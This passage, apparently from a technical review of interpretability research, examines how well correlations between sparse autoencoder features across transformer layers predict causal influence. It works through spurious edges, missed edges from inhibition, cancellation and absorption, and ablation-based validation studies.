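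Poduval and colleagues tried to separate carried-over information from new information by training each later SAE only on what the affine map failed to predict. The resulting dictionaries had fewer near-duplicate directions. When they replaced the activations of several layers with SAE reconstructions in a single run of Gemma 2 9B, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia-1.4B, however, ordinary SAEs did better on the same test when very few features could be active. Ordinary SAEs also usually did better at removing a misleading cue from a classifier without damaging the useful signal.

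However, the affine map doesn't cleanly separate copied information from new information. It is fitted by regression, so it also captures information that merely correlates with the earlier activations. In the "Burkina Faso" example, the map would use the "Faso" direction in layer 4 to predict the information about "Burkina" in layer 5. Subtracting the prediction would then remove that information, even though an attention head had only just brought it in.

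A layer may do a lot even when an affine map explains a high share of the variance. In one test, *Variance Is Not Importance* kept only the eight highest-variance directions out of 768, which together accounted for 95% of the variance. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. The remainder that the affine map fails to predict could likewise contain much of what matters for the model's output.

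### Few joint firings, billions of pairs

Other false edges come from too little data on rare features. With 10 million tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small were active together on ten tokens or fewer. With 2 million tokens, the share was at least 96%. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that correlations based on so few joint activations might be spurious.

Two rare features can correlate strongly because the same passages recur in text. If ten firings all come from copies of the same licence notice, they are closer to one observation than to ten, and any two features that respond to something in the notice could fire on the same tokens. If features fired on random tokens, chance would rarely produce a strong correlation. Two features that each fired on ten tokens chosen at random from 10 million would have a probability of about 1 in 100,000 of sharing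 even one, and one shared token would give a correlation of 0.1.

A single token can also dominate the Pearson correlation. Suppose two features each fire on 100 tokens and share only one of them. On the shared token, perhaps part of a garbled string, both have an activation of 50. On the other 99, each has an activation of 1. The correlation is approximately

$$r \approx \frac{50 \times 50}{50^2 + 99 \times 1^2} = \frac{2{,}500}{2{,}599} \approx 0.96$$

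One token in 10 million is enough to raise this pair's correlation above the 0.95 cut-off. The counting measures would not reveal the mistake, because under the 20% rule a feature here needs an activation of at least 10 to count as active. This excludes the 99 weaker firings, so Jaccard similarity, sufficiency and necessity all equal 1.

With about 6.6 billion pairs, even a false-positive rate of one in a million would give 6,600 false edges. Fewer than half of the roughly 270,000 features that have a next layer pass through at the 0.95 cut-off. If each of those has one match, the graph contains at most about 135,000 strong edges, and 6,600 would be around 5% of them. The actual false-positive rate is unknown, because Balcells and colleagues did not estimate how often correlations would exceed the cut-off by chance.

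*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) raises the same problem in tests of individual features. If researchers test 32,000 features at the usual 5% significance level and none has a real effect, about 1,600 will still appear significant. The paper argues that most reported discoveries may be false positives unless researchers correct for the number of tests.

Choosing the best match from a large dictionary has a similar effect, especially in small samples. Lan and colleagues used 10,000 tokens for the Llama comparison. If 1,000 features in one model each fired on a single random token, a feature in the other model that fired on only one token would have roughly a 10% chance of matching one of them perfectly. Chance matches probably don't explain their main results, because a comparison of two Pythia models gave about the same similarity scores with 90,000 tokens as with 30,000.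 They could account for some individual pairs.

Balcells and colleagues checked their sample size by recomputing the Pearson correlations on 100 million tokens, ten times as much text. The new scores had a mean absolute difference of 0.00019 from the originals, and the sets of pairs that never fired together overlapped by 97.7%. They conclude that the extra text has a negligible effect.

This doesn't show that the strong edges are stable, because nearly all the pairs in the average have correlations close to zero in both runs. Suppose each of the 24,576 upstream features in one layer had a single strong match, and these correlations all fell from 0.96 to 0.30 in the larger sample. Every strong edge between the two layers would disappear, but the mean difference over all 604 million pairs would be only 0.00003. If the average covered only the 14% of pairs with more than ten joint activations,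 the mean difference would be 0.00019, the same as the reported figure.

Such a collapse is very unlikely, since many strong pairs must involve common words and fire together thousands of times. But the reported average cannot rule it out or show how many of the rarer edges would disappear. A better check would be to count how many of the pairs that scored above 0.95 on 10 million tokens still do on 100 million.

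## Influence without correlation: edges that are missed

A correlation graph misses an edge when changing the upstream feature would change the downstream one but the pair's score falls below the cut-off. This is common with high cut-offs, for example when one feature fires much more often than the other. In some cases, a strong influence leaves a correlation close to zero, and lowering the cut-off wouldn't help much. The faithfulness assumption, which *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) summarizes as "no causation without correlation", assumes that such cases do not occur.

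### Inhibition

Suppose an upstream feature fires on 1% of tokens and always silences a downstream feature that would otherwise fire on a random 1%. In a sample of a million tokens, the downstream feature would have fired on 10,000, including about 100 where the upstream feature is active. It now fires on the other 9,900, and the correlation of the on/off values is

$$\varphi = \frac{0 - 10{,}000 \cdot 9{,}900}{\sqrt{10{,}000 \cdot 990{,}000 \cdot 9{,}900 \cdot 990{,}100}} \approx -0.01$$

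If the upstream feature always switched the downstream feature on instead of silencing it, the correlation would be 0.71. In both cases, the upstream feature fully determines whether the downstream feature fires when the upstream feature is active. Silencing changes the correlation much less because it can only remove joint firings, and there were only 100 of them.

Jaccard similarity, sufficiency and necessity are all zero for the silenced pair, as they are for any two features that never fire together. A test for less overlap than chance predicts would detect this pair, because independent features expected to fire together 100 times would almost never do so 0 times. The test would fail for rarer features. If each fires on one token in 10,000, chance predicts only 0.1 joint firings in 10 million tokens, so finding none is not evidence of suppression. Even when overlap is clearly below chance,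 the reason may be that the features respond to different kinds of text. A feature for French verbs and one for Python indentation will rarely fire together, whether or not either suppresses the other.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with neurons that fire rarely. In *Identification of excitatory-inhibitory links and network topology in large-scale neuronal assemblies*, Pastore, Massobrio and colleagues (2018) note that correlation is much more sensitive to excitation than to inhibition, and that inhibition only shows when the target neuron otherwise fires steadily. Their method subtracts the average correlation over a range of time delays, so that a brief dip stands out. In simulated networks of 1,000 neurons, it identified inhibitory links with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two features at the same token have no time delay between them, so this method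 doesn't carry over directly.

### Effects that cancel

As the formula for an omitted sibling implies, a sibling can also hide a real influence. Suppose a downstream pre-activation is

$$h = 0.8\,z_1 - z_2$$

where the two upstream activations each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Feature 1 then has zero correlation with $h$, although ablating it lowers $h$ by 0.8 for each unit of its activation.

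The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) cites a proof that such cancellation has probability zero in a standard class of linear systems with random coefficients, but also cites work showing that apparent violations are surprisingly common in finite samples.

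A graph with a cut-off needs a stronger assumption, which *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes as $\lambda$-strong faithfulness. It requires every causally connected pair to have a correlation larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value. With a cut-off of 0.1, the graph in the example above would miss feature 1 if its influence were between about 0.74 and 0.86. With a cut-off of 0.95, it would miss any positive influence below about 2.6. Training also doesn't set a model's weights at random, so a model could learn to balance two effects because the balance is useful.

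Two paths from the same cause can also cancel. Marx and colleagues retell an example by Hesslow (1976), in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. If the two effects balance, taking the pill and having thrombosis are uncorrelated. The same happens in a language model if a later attention head erases what a feature has written. The zero correlation then matches the total effect and misses only the direct one. In the sibling case, however, ablating feature 1 leaves feature 2 in place, so the total effect is nonzero.

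### Exclusive-or and other joint causes

An exclusive-or feature fires when exactly one of its two inputs is active. If the inputs are independent and each fires half the time, the feature also fires half the time, whether or not a given input is active. It therefore has zero correlation with each input, even though the two together determine it completely.

This is a standard counterexample to faithfulness, but SAE features rarely fire half the time. If each input fires on a share $p$ of tokens, the correlation between either input and the exclusive-or feature is

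$$\varphi = \frac{1 - 2p}{\sqrt{2\,(1 - 2p + 2p^2)}}$$

For an AND feature, which fires only when both inputs are active, it is $\sqrt{p/(1+p)}$. Sparsity has opposite effects on the two:

| Share of tokens on which each input fires | Correlation with exclusive-or feature | Correlation with AND feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0.58 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.10 |

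When each input fires on 1% of tokens, the two coincide on only one token in 10,000, so an exclusive-or feature behaves almost exactly like one that fires when either input is active. Exclusive-or is therefore mostly a theoretical worry for sparse features. AND features are more likely to be missed in practice, because an AND feature fires on only a hundredth of the tokens where each input fires. Its correlation with each input is 0.0995, which would just miss a cut-off of 0.1. Measuring necessity would still reveal the connection, with a perfect score for both inputs.

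Marx and colleagues show that testing three variables together can find dependencies that testing pairs would miss. This is difficult for SAE features because there are so many combinations. Two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small have about 7.4 trillion combinations of two upstream features and one downstream feature, roughly 12,000 times the number of upstream-downstream pairs.

### A search for joint causes

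Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, searched for joint causes in one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They looked for triples made up of a state feature from the residual stream before the layer, an update feature from the layer's MLP output, and a target feature from the residual stream after the layer.

To keep the search manageable, they stored only the 64 most active features per token from each SAE. At each token they kept the triples with the largest product of three numbers: the state activation, the update activation, and the change in the target when they subtracted the MLP's output from the residual stream and encoded the result again. This subtraction is a simple intervention, so the selection isn't purely correlational. The search produced 199 million candidate triples over 20 million tokens.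 After dropping those with too few activations or joint firings and pruning the rest, they had 262,735.

They ranked these by an interaction score. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t \mid s, u] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[t]}{\text{std}(t)}$$

where $t$ is the target's activation and the conditions say which of the state feature $s$ and update feature $u$ are active. If the target averages 0.1 overall, 0.3 when the state feature is active, 0.5 when the update feature is active and 2.7 when both are, the numerator is 2.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 4. The AND feature from the last row of the table would score 98, despite its correlation of 0.10 with each input.

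A common cause could also produce a high score, so Droste and colleagues tested the triples by ablation. At tokens where the state and update features were both active, they removed the update feature's contribution from the MLP output and encoded the residual stream again. They called an effect strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Only 38,125 of the 262,735 triples (14.5%) showed a strong effect, even though the selection had used far more information than a pairwise correlation does.

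This threshold is stricter for some targets than for others. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula implies, a target that fires on half of them with an activation of 5 has a standard deviation of 2.5 and passes only if its activation falls to zero. A target that fires with the same strength on one token in 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.05, so its activation only needs to fall by 0.1. The test also had no comparison group of random triples, so we can't tell from the 14.5% how much the selection improved on chance.

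Passing the test also doesn't establish a joint cause, because the ablation removes only the update feature. A triple can pass even if the state feature contributes nothing. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues ablated the state feature instead and measured the update feature. Among the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% showed a strong effect, with a median of about 41 standard deviations. This shows that state features can drive update features, at least among pairs chosen this way.

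The study mainly tested whether matching decoder directions by cosine similarity would have found the strong triples. It would have missed most of them. In 88.0% of the strong triples, neither the state feature nor the update feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target, and in 62.1% neither reached 0.4. High similarity was still a good predictor of a strong effect, which occurred in 70.2% of the 3,211 triples where the update and target features reached 0.7.

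Effects can be strong at a low cosine because the cosine between two decoder directions leaves out the size of the update feature's activation and the target's encoder direction. The 88.0% is evidence against relying on cosine matching, but it doesn't measure how many influences a correlation score would miss. To estimate that, Droste and colleagues would have had to ablate triples that their activation statistics rejected. They describe their collection as aimed at precision and don't claim that it is exhaustive.

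The result for a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, was weaker. Droste and colleagues found 231,198 triples between layers 21 and 22 but tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked, of which 12,139 (about 40%) had a strong effect. This percentage isn't comparable with Pythia's 14.5% because it leaves out the lower-ranked triples. In 53.6% of the strong triples, both cosines were below 0.7. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update and target would have included 68.2% of the strong ones, so cosine matching would have found many of the largest effects in this model.

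### Features that are nearly always on

Correlation can miss the influence of a feature that is always on, because its activation may vary very little. Suppose an upstream feature has an average activation of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each unit adds 0.3 to a downstream pre-activation. If the combined effect of all other inputs to the downstream feature is independent and has a standard deviation of 1, the upstream activation and this pre-activation have a correlation of 0.03. Ablating the upstream feature would still lower the pre-activation by about 1.5 at every token, which could switch the downstream feature off almost everywhere.

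The counting measures are no better. When a feature is active on every token, its correlation in on/off values is undefined, its PMI with every partner is 0 and its necessity for every partner is 1. Such a feature acts like a constant, so it arguably doesn't explain why its target fires on one token rather than another. Leaving out its edges is therefore reasonable in a graph meant to explain differences between tokens, but not in one meant to predict ablations.

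SAEs do learn features that fire very often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed these features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned far fewer frequent features. They conclude that such features reflect something in the model rather than an accident of training.

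Some features seem to stand for different things in different texts. One pair of features in layer 12 appeared to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature or the other, then used a language model to judge which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. It rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. A downstream feature for healthcare might depend on such a feature in one document but not in another, and a correlation over a whole corpus would average this dependence away. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the features have a single general meaning that is hard to recognise.

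### Influence from other tokens

Correlation graphs usually compare activations at the same token, so they can miss influence that attention carries from other tokens. The "Burkina Faso" example has a missing edge as well as a false one. The layer 5 feature depends on a layer 4 feature for "Burkina" one token earlier, but their correlation is about zero because the features almost never fire on the same token.

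*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt about Aunt Sally. Many edges run from an "Aunt" feature on the first "Aunt" to a feature on "Sally" that detects that the last token was "Aunt". Shifting one set of activations by a token would reveal this link. In the next step, information about "Sally" moves to the second "Aunt". No fixed shift would reveal this step, because the distance between the two tokens varies from text to text. Scoring whole blocks of text would capture both steps, but it would also capture pairs of concepts that merely share a topic, such as "teaspoon" and "salt".

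Features also affect how much one token attends to another, and the influence of a feature at one token depends on which features are active at the other. Haiku completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" (large). When Kamath and colleagues inhibited features for "opposite" at the receiving token, the model began to predict synonyms of "small" instead.

An "opposite" feature could help activate features for "large", "cold" or "dark", depending on the adjective. Suppose it fires on 1,000 tokens in a million and helps activate 50 different answer features on 20 tokens each. If each answer feature fires on 1,000 tokens in total, the "opposite" feature has a correlation of only about 0.02 with any of them. The correlations are low because its influence, though strong wherever it applies, is spread over many targets.

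Attention can also hide inhibition. A head's attention weights sum to one across tokens, so a feature that draws attention to one token reduces attention to the others. Even with access to the model's weights, Kamath and colleagues have to look for important effects of this kind by hand.

### Influence that the dictionary hides

All these examples assume that the SAE has a feature for the cause and that this feature fires whenever the cause is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows that features often fail to fire when the cause is present. In a layer 3 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead.

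Feature 1085 responds to variants of the word "short", and its decoder direction has a small component along the "starts with S" direction. This component is about a fifth as large as in feature 6510, but feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect of any feature. After they removed that component, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

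Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can represent both facts with one active feature instead of two. In an artificial dataset, they put a broad concept in 25% of examples and a narrower one in 5%, always together with the broad one. The SAE's feature for the broad concept stopped firing whenever the narrow concept was present. It therefore fired on 20% of examples, which limits its correlation to 0.87 with a downstream feature that follows the broad concept exactly. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested.

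The edge from the absorbing feature is even easier to miss. Suppose 10,000 tokens in a million start with S, a later feature fires on all of them, and 100 of them are "short". The "short" feature could alone cause the later feature to fire on those 100 tokens and still have an on/off correlation of only 0.10 with it. Sufficiency would be 1 whether or not the "short" feature had absorbed anything.

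An SAE may also divide concepts differently from the model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a model that represents blue and red squares and circles, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE would tend to learn one feature for each combination, such as "blue square", because then only one feature is active at a time. No upstream feature would then represent colour alone. If there were 20 equally common shapes instead of two, and blue objects were rare in the text, a later feature for "blue" could have a correlation of only about 0.22 with each of the 20 upstream features that include the colour.

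If the cause lies in the SAE's reconstruction error, no feature matches it even partially. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors of their residual stream SAEs hurt the model's performance on a task much more than removing the errors of the attention and MLP SAEs. In their graphs, an edge from an error node shows that a downstream feature depends on something outside the dictionary. In a correlation graph, the same feature may appear to have no cause, or may be linked to features that happen to fire on the same tokens.

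## How well correlation predicts the effect of an intervention

False edges and missed edges both occur, but we can't tell from examples how common they are in a real graph. Measuring that requires intervening on features and comparing the results with the correlations. Some researchers have done this for individual pairs of features, while others have compared whole sets of downstream features or intervened on groups of features chosen by correlation.

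### Ablating pairs with low and high scores

Balcells and colleagues divided the range of each of the four measures into ten equal bins, such as Pearson correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. They drew ten random feature pairs from every bin for each of the eleven pairs of neighbouring layers, giving 110 feature pairs per bin and 1,100 per measure. They ablated the upstream feature of each pair, with the reconstruction error restored, and recorded the absolute change in the downstream feature's average activation.

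The average effect rose with the score for all four measures, and the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the scores are at least weak indicators of the true effect. They show the effects as box plots but don't quantify the strength of the relationship. Still, this is evidence that the scores carry causal information. The low-scoring pairs serve as a comparison group, which the ablation test by Droste and colleagues lacked.

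The relationship between correlation and effect may look weak partly because of the units. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, but Balcells and colleagues recorded effects in units of downstream activation. Suppose ablating one upstream feature lowers its downstream partner from 1 to 0, and ablating another lowers its partner from 40 to 38. The recorded effects are 1 and 2, so the second pair ranks higher even though its downstream activation fell by only 5%. Dividing each effect by the downstream feature's standard deviation would put the pairs on a common scale. This could matter a lot in GPT-2 small, whose features differ widely in their maximum activations.

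Ignoring the sign of the effect creates the opposite bias, making the scores look better than they are. If two features correlate positively, we expect the downstream feature to fall when the upstream one is removed. If it rises instead, the upstream feature was suppressing it, and the correlation had the wrong sign. The test counts both results as equally good support for the score.

The bins also don't show what share of a graph's edges are real. Most pairs of features have scores close to zero, and high-scoring pairs are presumably much rarer than low-scoring ones. Balcells and colleagues draw one of their graphs with a Jaccard cut-off of 0.1, so pairs just above the cut-off could supply most of its edges. If the share of real edges rose steadily from 10% in the bin that starts at 0.1 to 90% in the bin that starts at 0.9, and each bin contained a tenth as many pairs as the one below it,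 the average over the nine bins would be 50%, but only 11% of the edges in the graph would be real.

The most helpful number for someone using the graph would be the share of pairs above the cut-off whose ablation has more than some minimum effect. A sample of 110 pairs is enough to estimate this share to within about nine percentage points.

Even that share would mix edges where the skip connection copies a feature with edges where a layer computes something new. The highest bins probably contain many pass-through features, for which the skip connection nearly guarantees an effect, so the scores could predict effects well for copies but badly for new computation. Sorting the tested pairs by $v_i \cdot e_j$, the fixed part of the push through the skip connection, would help to separate the two.

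### Shared targets in a single-cell model

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* makes the stronger claim that co-activation validates its causal edges. Its main experiment ablated 30 features in each of four layers of Geneformer, the transformer for gene activity, using 200 cells. Between 91% and 95% of the downstream features affected by these ablations also had an edge in a graph based on pointwise mutual information (PMI).

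High overlap with the PMI targets is weak evidence that correlation predicts the effect of an intervention, because nearly all of the 4,608 features in each layer are the target of some PMI edge. Any random set of downstream features would also overlap with them almost completely.

| Layers | PMI targets, out of 4,608 | Overlap expected by chance | Observed overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
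| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

Across the three rows, about 2,760 of the 2,990 causal targets are also PMI targets, compared with about 2,739 expected by chance. The difference of 21 is within random variation. Even with a lower base rate, the comparison could not have checked individual edges, because the two graphs had no upstream features in common.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) provides the base rate needed to compare individual edges. The study ablated all 4,065 layer 5 features that fired often enough and found 443,381 significant edges to layer 11, or 2.4% of the 18.7 million possible edges. If 20% of the PMI edges between these layers had a causal counterpart, well above that base rate, co-activation would be useful for finding candidates, even though four out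 of five of its edges would be false.

Some of the 2.4% may be noise, because Kendiukhov applied the same kind of rule for keeping edges as *Causal Circuit Tracing* to only 20 cells per feature. The rule requires the average effect to reach half a standard deviation and most cells to agree on the direction. With 20 cells, normally distributed effects that vary around zero would meet the first requirement about 4% of the time, and both requirements somewhat less often.

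The ablations are more informative about suppression, which measures of joint firing tend to miss. In the main Geneformer experiment, ablating the upstream feature lowered the downstream feature's activation on 80.1% of the causal edges, so the upstream feature had been supporting it. (*Causal Circuit Tracing* calls these edges "inhibitory", after the effect of the ablation.) On the remaining 19.9%, the upstream feature had been suppressing its target. The suppressing share ranged from 11% to 35% across four combinations of model, SAEs and cells. If language models are similar, a graph built on positive correlations would represent a sizeable minority of edges poorly.

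### Ablating and amplifying groups

Deng and colleagues found evidence more favourable to correlation. They intervened on clusters of features that correlate above 0.9 within a prompt, setting every feature in one cluster to zero and raising the features of another. In one example, they asked Gemma 2 2B for the language of China while ablating the China cluster and amplifying the Nigeria cluster. The model's top answer was "English", with a probability of 71%, followed by "Yoruba".

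The interventions were tested on three tasks, each combining a concept, such as China or the word "love", with a relation, such as capital city or French translation. An intervention succeeded if the model gave the answer that matched the amplified clusters.

| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
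| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These are good results for the first two tasks, especially since Deng and colleagues worded the test prompts differently from the ones used to find the clusters. The effects were also fairly specific. Ablating the country clusters left accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translation. Ablating the verb clusters was less specific and reduced accuracy on country facts to 73%.

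For the country task, Deng and colleagues selected clusters by hand after seeing how ablating them changed the model's answers. For the other two tasks, no single cluster was enough, so they combined several that seemed relevant and had large effects. On a typical prompt, only two or three clusters affected the output much more than the others did. Most clusters that passed the correlation cut-off therefore mattered little to the answer, and it took an intervention to find the ones that did matter.

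The experiments also don't test the arrows inside a cluster. Suppose five features in five successive layers all fire on the word "China", and each writes part of a direction that only the last layer reads. Their activations would correlate perfectly, and ablating all five would remove the information about China, but the arrows between them would be false because none of the five reads what the others write. Confirming an arrow would require ablating one feature and measuring the effect on the next.

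Deng and colleagues compared their clusters with a simpler method, intervening on only the feature with the largest effect. For country facts, the single-feature method succeeded in 83% of cases for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for the clusters. Intervening on a group is clearly better than intervening on one feature, but testing whether correlation is a good way to choose the group would require comparing each cluster with an equally large set of the features that have the biggest individual effects.

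### Steering with features that correlate with success

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, correlate features with correct answers instead of with other features. They have a model answer questions, then correlate each feature's highest activation over the generated tokens with whether the answer was right. To steer the model, they add the decoder directions of features chosen by this correlation to the residual stream. Their most successful version uses the most positively correlated feature in each layer and scales its direction by its average activation on correct answers.

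On Gemma 2 2B, the intervention raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2% to 55.5%. The score on HarmBench, which measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, rose from 46.6% to 73.8%. But accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, fell from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs.

Cho and colleagues argue that these improvements demonstrate causal influence because they come from an intervention. This is right for the added directions as a set, on the tasks where the model improved, but less clear for individual features. When Cho and colleagues added only the feature with the highest correlation, the average HarmBench score did not change, and MMLU accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

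Adding a direction can also improve a model's performance even if the model never relied on that direction before. Cho and colleagues attribute the HarmBench gain mostly to more refusals rather than better judgment about which requests are harmful. Many of the features they selected for multiple-choice tests relate to structured output, so some of the gain on those tests may come from answering in the expected format.

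It is also unclear whether correlation beats other ways of choosing features. Selecting by mutual information, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, gave 55.0% on MMLU and 65.4% on HarmBench. The gap between the two methods on MMLU is smaller than the variation between runs, and on HarmBench the runs varied by 9 to 14 points. *CorrSteer* does support using correlation to find candidate features with little compute. Guo and colleagues also accept this use, although they found that correlation predicts the size of an effect poorly.

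### What ablation can miss

All these comparisons treat the result of an intervention as the truth. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interventions on one component at a time can miss real causes. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Without one of the throws, the bottle still breaks, so neither throw seems to matter.

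Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation test can miss real edges. If two upstream features can each activate a downstream feature alone, ablating one of them will have no effect. A pair with a high correlation and no ablation effect could therefore be a false edge, or a real one masked by another upstream feature. To the extent that this masking occurs, the test underestimates how well correlation identifies real edges.

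Ablating two siblings together can reveal whether this is happening. Suppose a downstream feature has an activation of 2 when both siblings are active. The table shows its activation after each ablation in three cases.

| Ablated | Either sibling is enough | Contributions add up | Target needs both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sibling 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sibling 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
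| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Effect of ablating both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The separate ablations show no effect only when either sibling is enough on its own, and the joint effect is then larger than the sum of the separate ones. This requires a response that levels off, as some responses through the MLP may do. Contributions through the skip connection add up in the pre-activation, so they cannot mask each other's effects there. Mueller concedes that multiple causes in neural networks are generally additive, and that simultaneous causes that are each sufficient had not yet been demonstrated in large language models.

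Kendiukhov's results suggest that hidden siblings are rare in Geneformer, although the study's title includes the phrase "massive redundancy". Kendiukhov took eight groups of three features, most of them from the same biological pathway, and ablated the features in each group one at a time, in pairs and all together. On average, ablating two features had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 0.59 times the sum. In the table, a ratio below 1 corresponds to the case where the target needs both siblings. Siblings that hide each other would push the ratio above 1, which clearly happened in only 7 of 5,000 measurements on downstream features (0.14%).

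Even the low ratios could partly result from how they were calculated. If Kendiukhov used effects divided by their standard deviation, as for the edges, the ratios would fall below 1 even without redundancy. When two equal effects add up and vary independently from cell to cell, their sum has twice the mean of one effect but only $\sqrt{2}$ times its standard deviation. The expected ratio is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for two features and $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ for three, close to what Kendiukhov found.

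The evidence is better for backups, which become active only when the main cause is gone. Mueller points to attention heads that take over when researchers ablate other heads. Ablating a backup has no effect while the main cause is intact. Backups probably matter more for edges across several layers than for edges between neighbouring layers, because a backup has to come late enough in the model to respond to the ablation.

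Mueller recommends supplementing ablation with the reverse intervention, setting a feature to a high activation on inputs where it is normally inactive. If either of two siblings is enough to activate a target, turning one on when both are off will reveal its influence. This test can also go wrong, because it may create combinations of features that never occur in real text.

Ablation results also depend on the inputs. *Causal Circuit Tracing* repeated its experiment with the same SAEs but different cells. Between layers 0 and 5, upstream features averaged 236 significant edges each in cells from a leukaemia cell line, but only 75 in a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells. The effect of one DNA-damage feature on another fell from 3.84 standard deviations to 1.30. Part of the drop may be due to the choice of upstream features, which favoured those with clear biological labels in the leukaemia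 cells. But an edge can evidently be significant in one dataset and not in another, so a fair comparison would take the correlations and the ablation effects from the same data.

### Attribution graphs as the reference

Checking a correlation graph against an attribution graph avoids the many runs that ablation takes, but the result depends on what the attribution graph leaves out. Marks and colleagues, for instance, weight every edge in their circuits by its influence on a chosen output. Their circuit for how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists contains a layer 3 feature for the next item in a sequence, but no edges leading into that feature.

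Mueller rebuilt the circuit with this feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit included a chain of earlier features: detectors for specific numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1, and for increasing sequences in layer 2. If a correlation graph had included the edges in this chain, they would have counted as false in a comparison with the original circuit.

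Gradients also miss downstream features that an ablation switches on, which Li found to be common in TopK SAEs. For neighbouring layers, there may be little reason to rely on gradients. Li timed 48 interventions at one token position in a small Pythia model on an A100 GPU. Recomputing the next layer exactly took 2.93 milliseconds, while the gradient method that reselects the active features took 10.3 milliseconds. At the first rate, a million positions would take about 49 minutes. Larger models would take longer, and this covers only effects at the same token, but testing many edges directly looks feasible.

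Testing edges one layer at a time does not establish that the start of a longer path affects its end. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

Li's experiments show that chaining feature-to-feature predictions can produce large errors. Li predicted how an intervention would change the features one layer later, decoded that change, and used it to predict the features of the layer after that. The error was 0.884, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Following the intervention through both layers in the full residual stream gave an error of 0.053. The decoded change left out the change in the SAE's reconstruction error, which is also part of the next layer's input. So for a chain like the one about panic, five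 successful tests of neighbouring features would not show that the layer 0 feature influences the layer 5 feature. Showing that would require ablating the layer 0 feature and measuring the effect on the layer 5 feature.

Attribution graphs also change when researchers retrain the SAEs. Li trained eight pairs of SAEs on the same two layers of Pythia-70M, mostly with different random seeds, and tried to reconstruct the graph of one training run from the graph of another. Matching each feature with at most one counterpart scored 0.22, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than an empty graph. Allowing each feature to correspond to a combination of features in the other run raised the score to 0.57. Only a fifth of the decoder directions matched a single direction in the other run.

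Much of the instability comes from the TopK cut-off. When Li reconstructed only the part of the graph involving active features, the score was 0.85 if the other run's graph included all its features, but 0.47 with only the active ones. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of that drop. The two runs seem to represent much the same connections, but a feature just above the cut-off in one run may have counterparts just below it in the other.

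Correlation graphs are built from SAE features, so retraining the SAEs should affect the graphs. An ablation can confirm an edge between features in one pair of SAEs, but a second pair trained on the same model can spread the same influence over several weaker edges. Repeating the correlations and ablations with SAEs trained from another seed would show how many of the confirmed edges depend on the training run.

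## Methods that keep the data but weaken the assumptions

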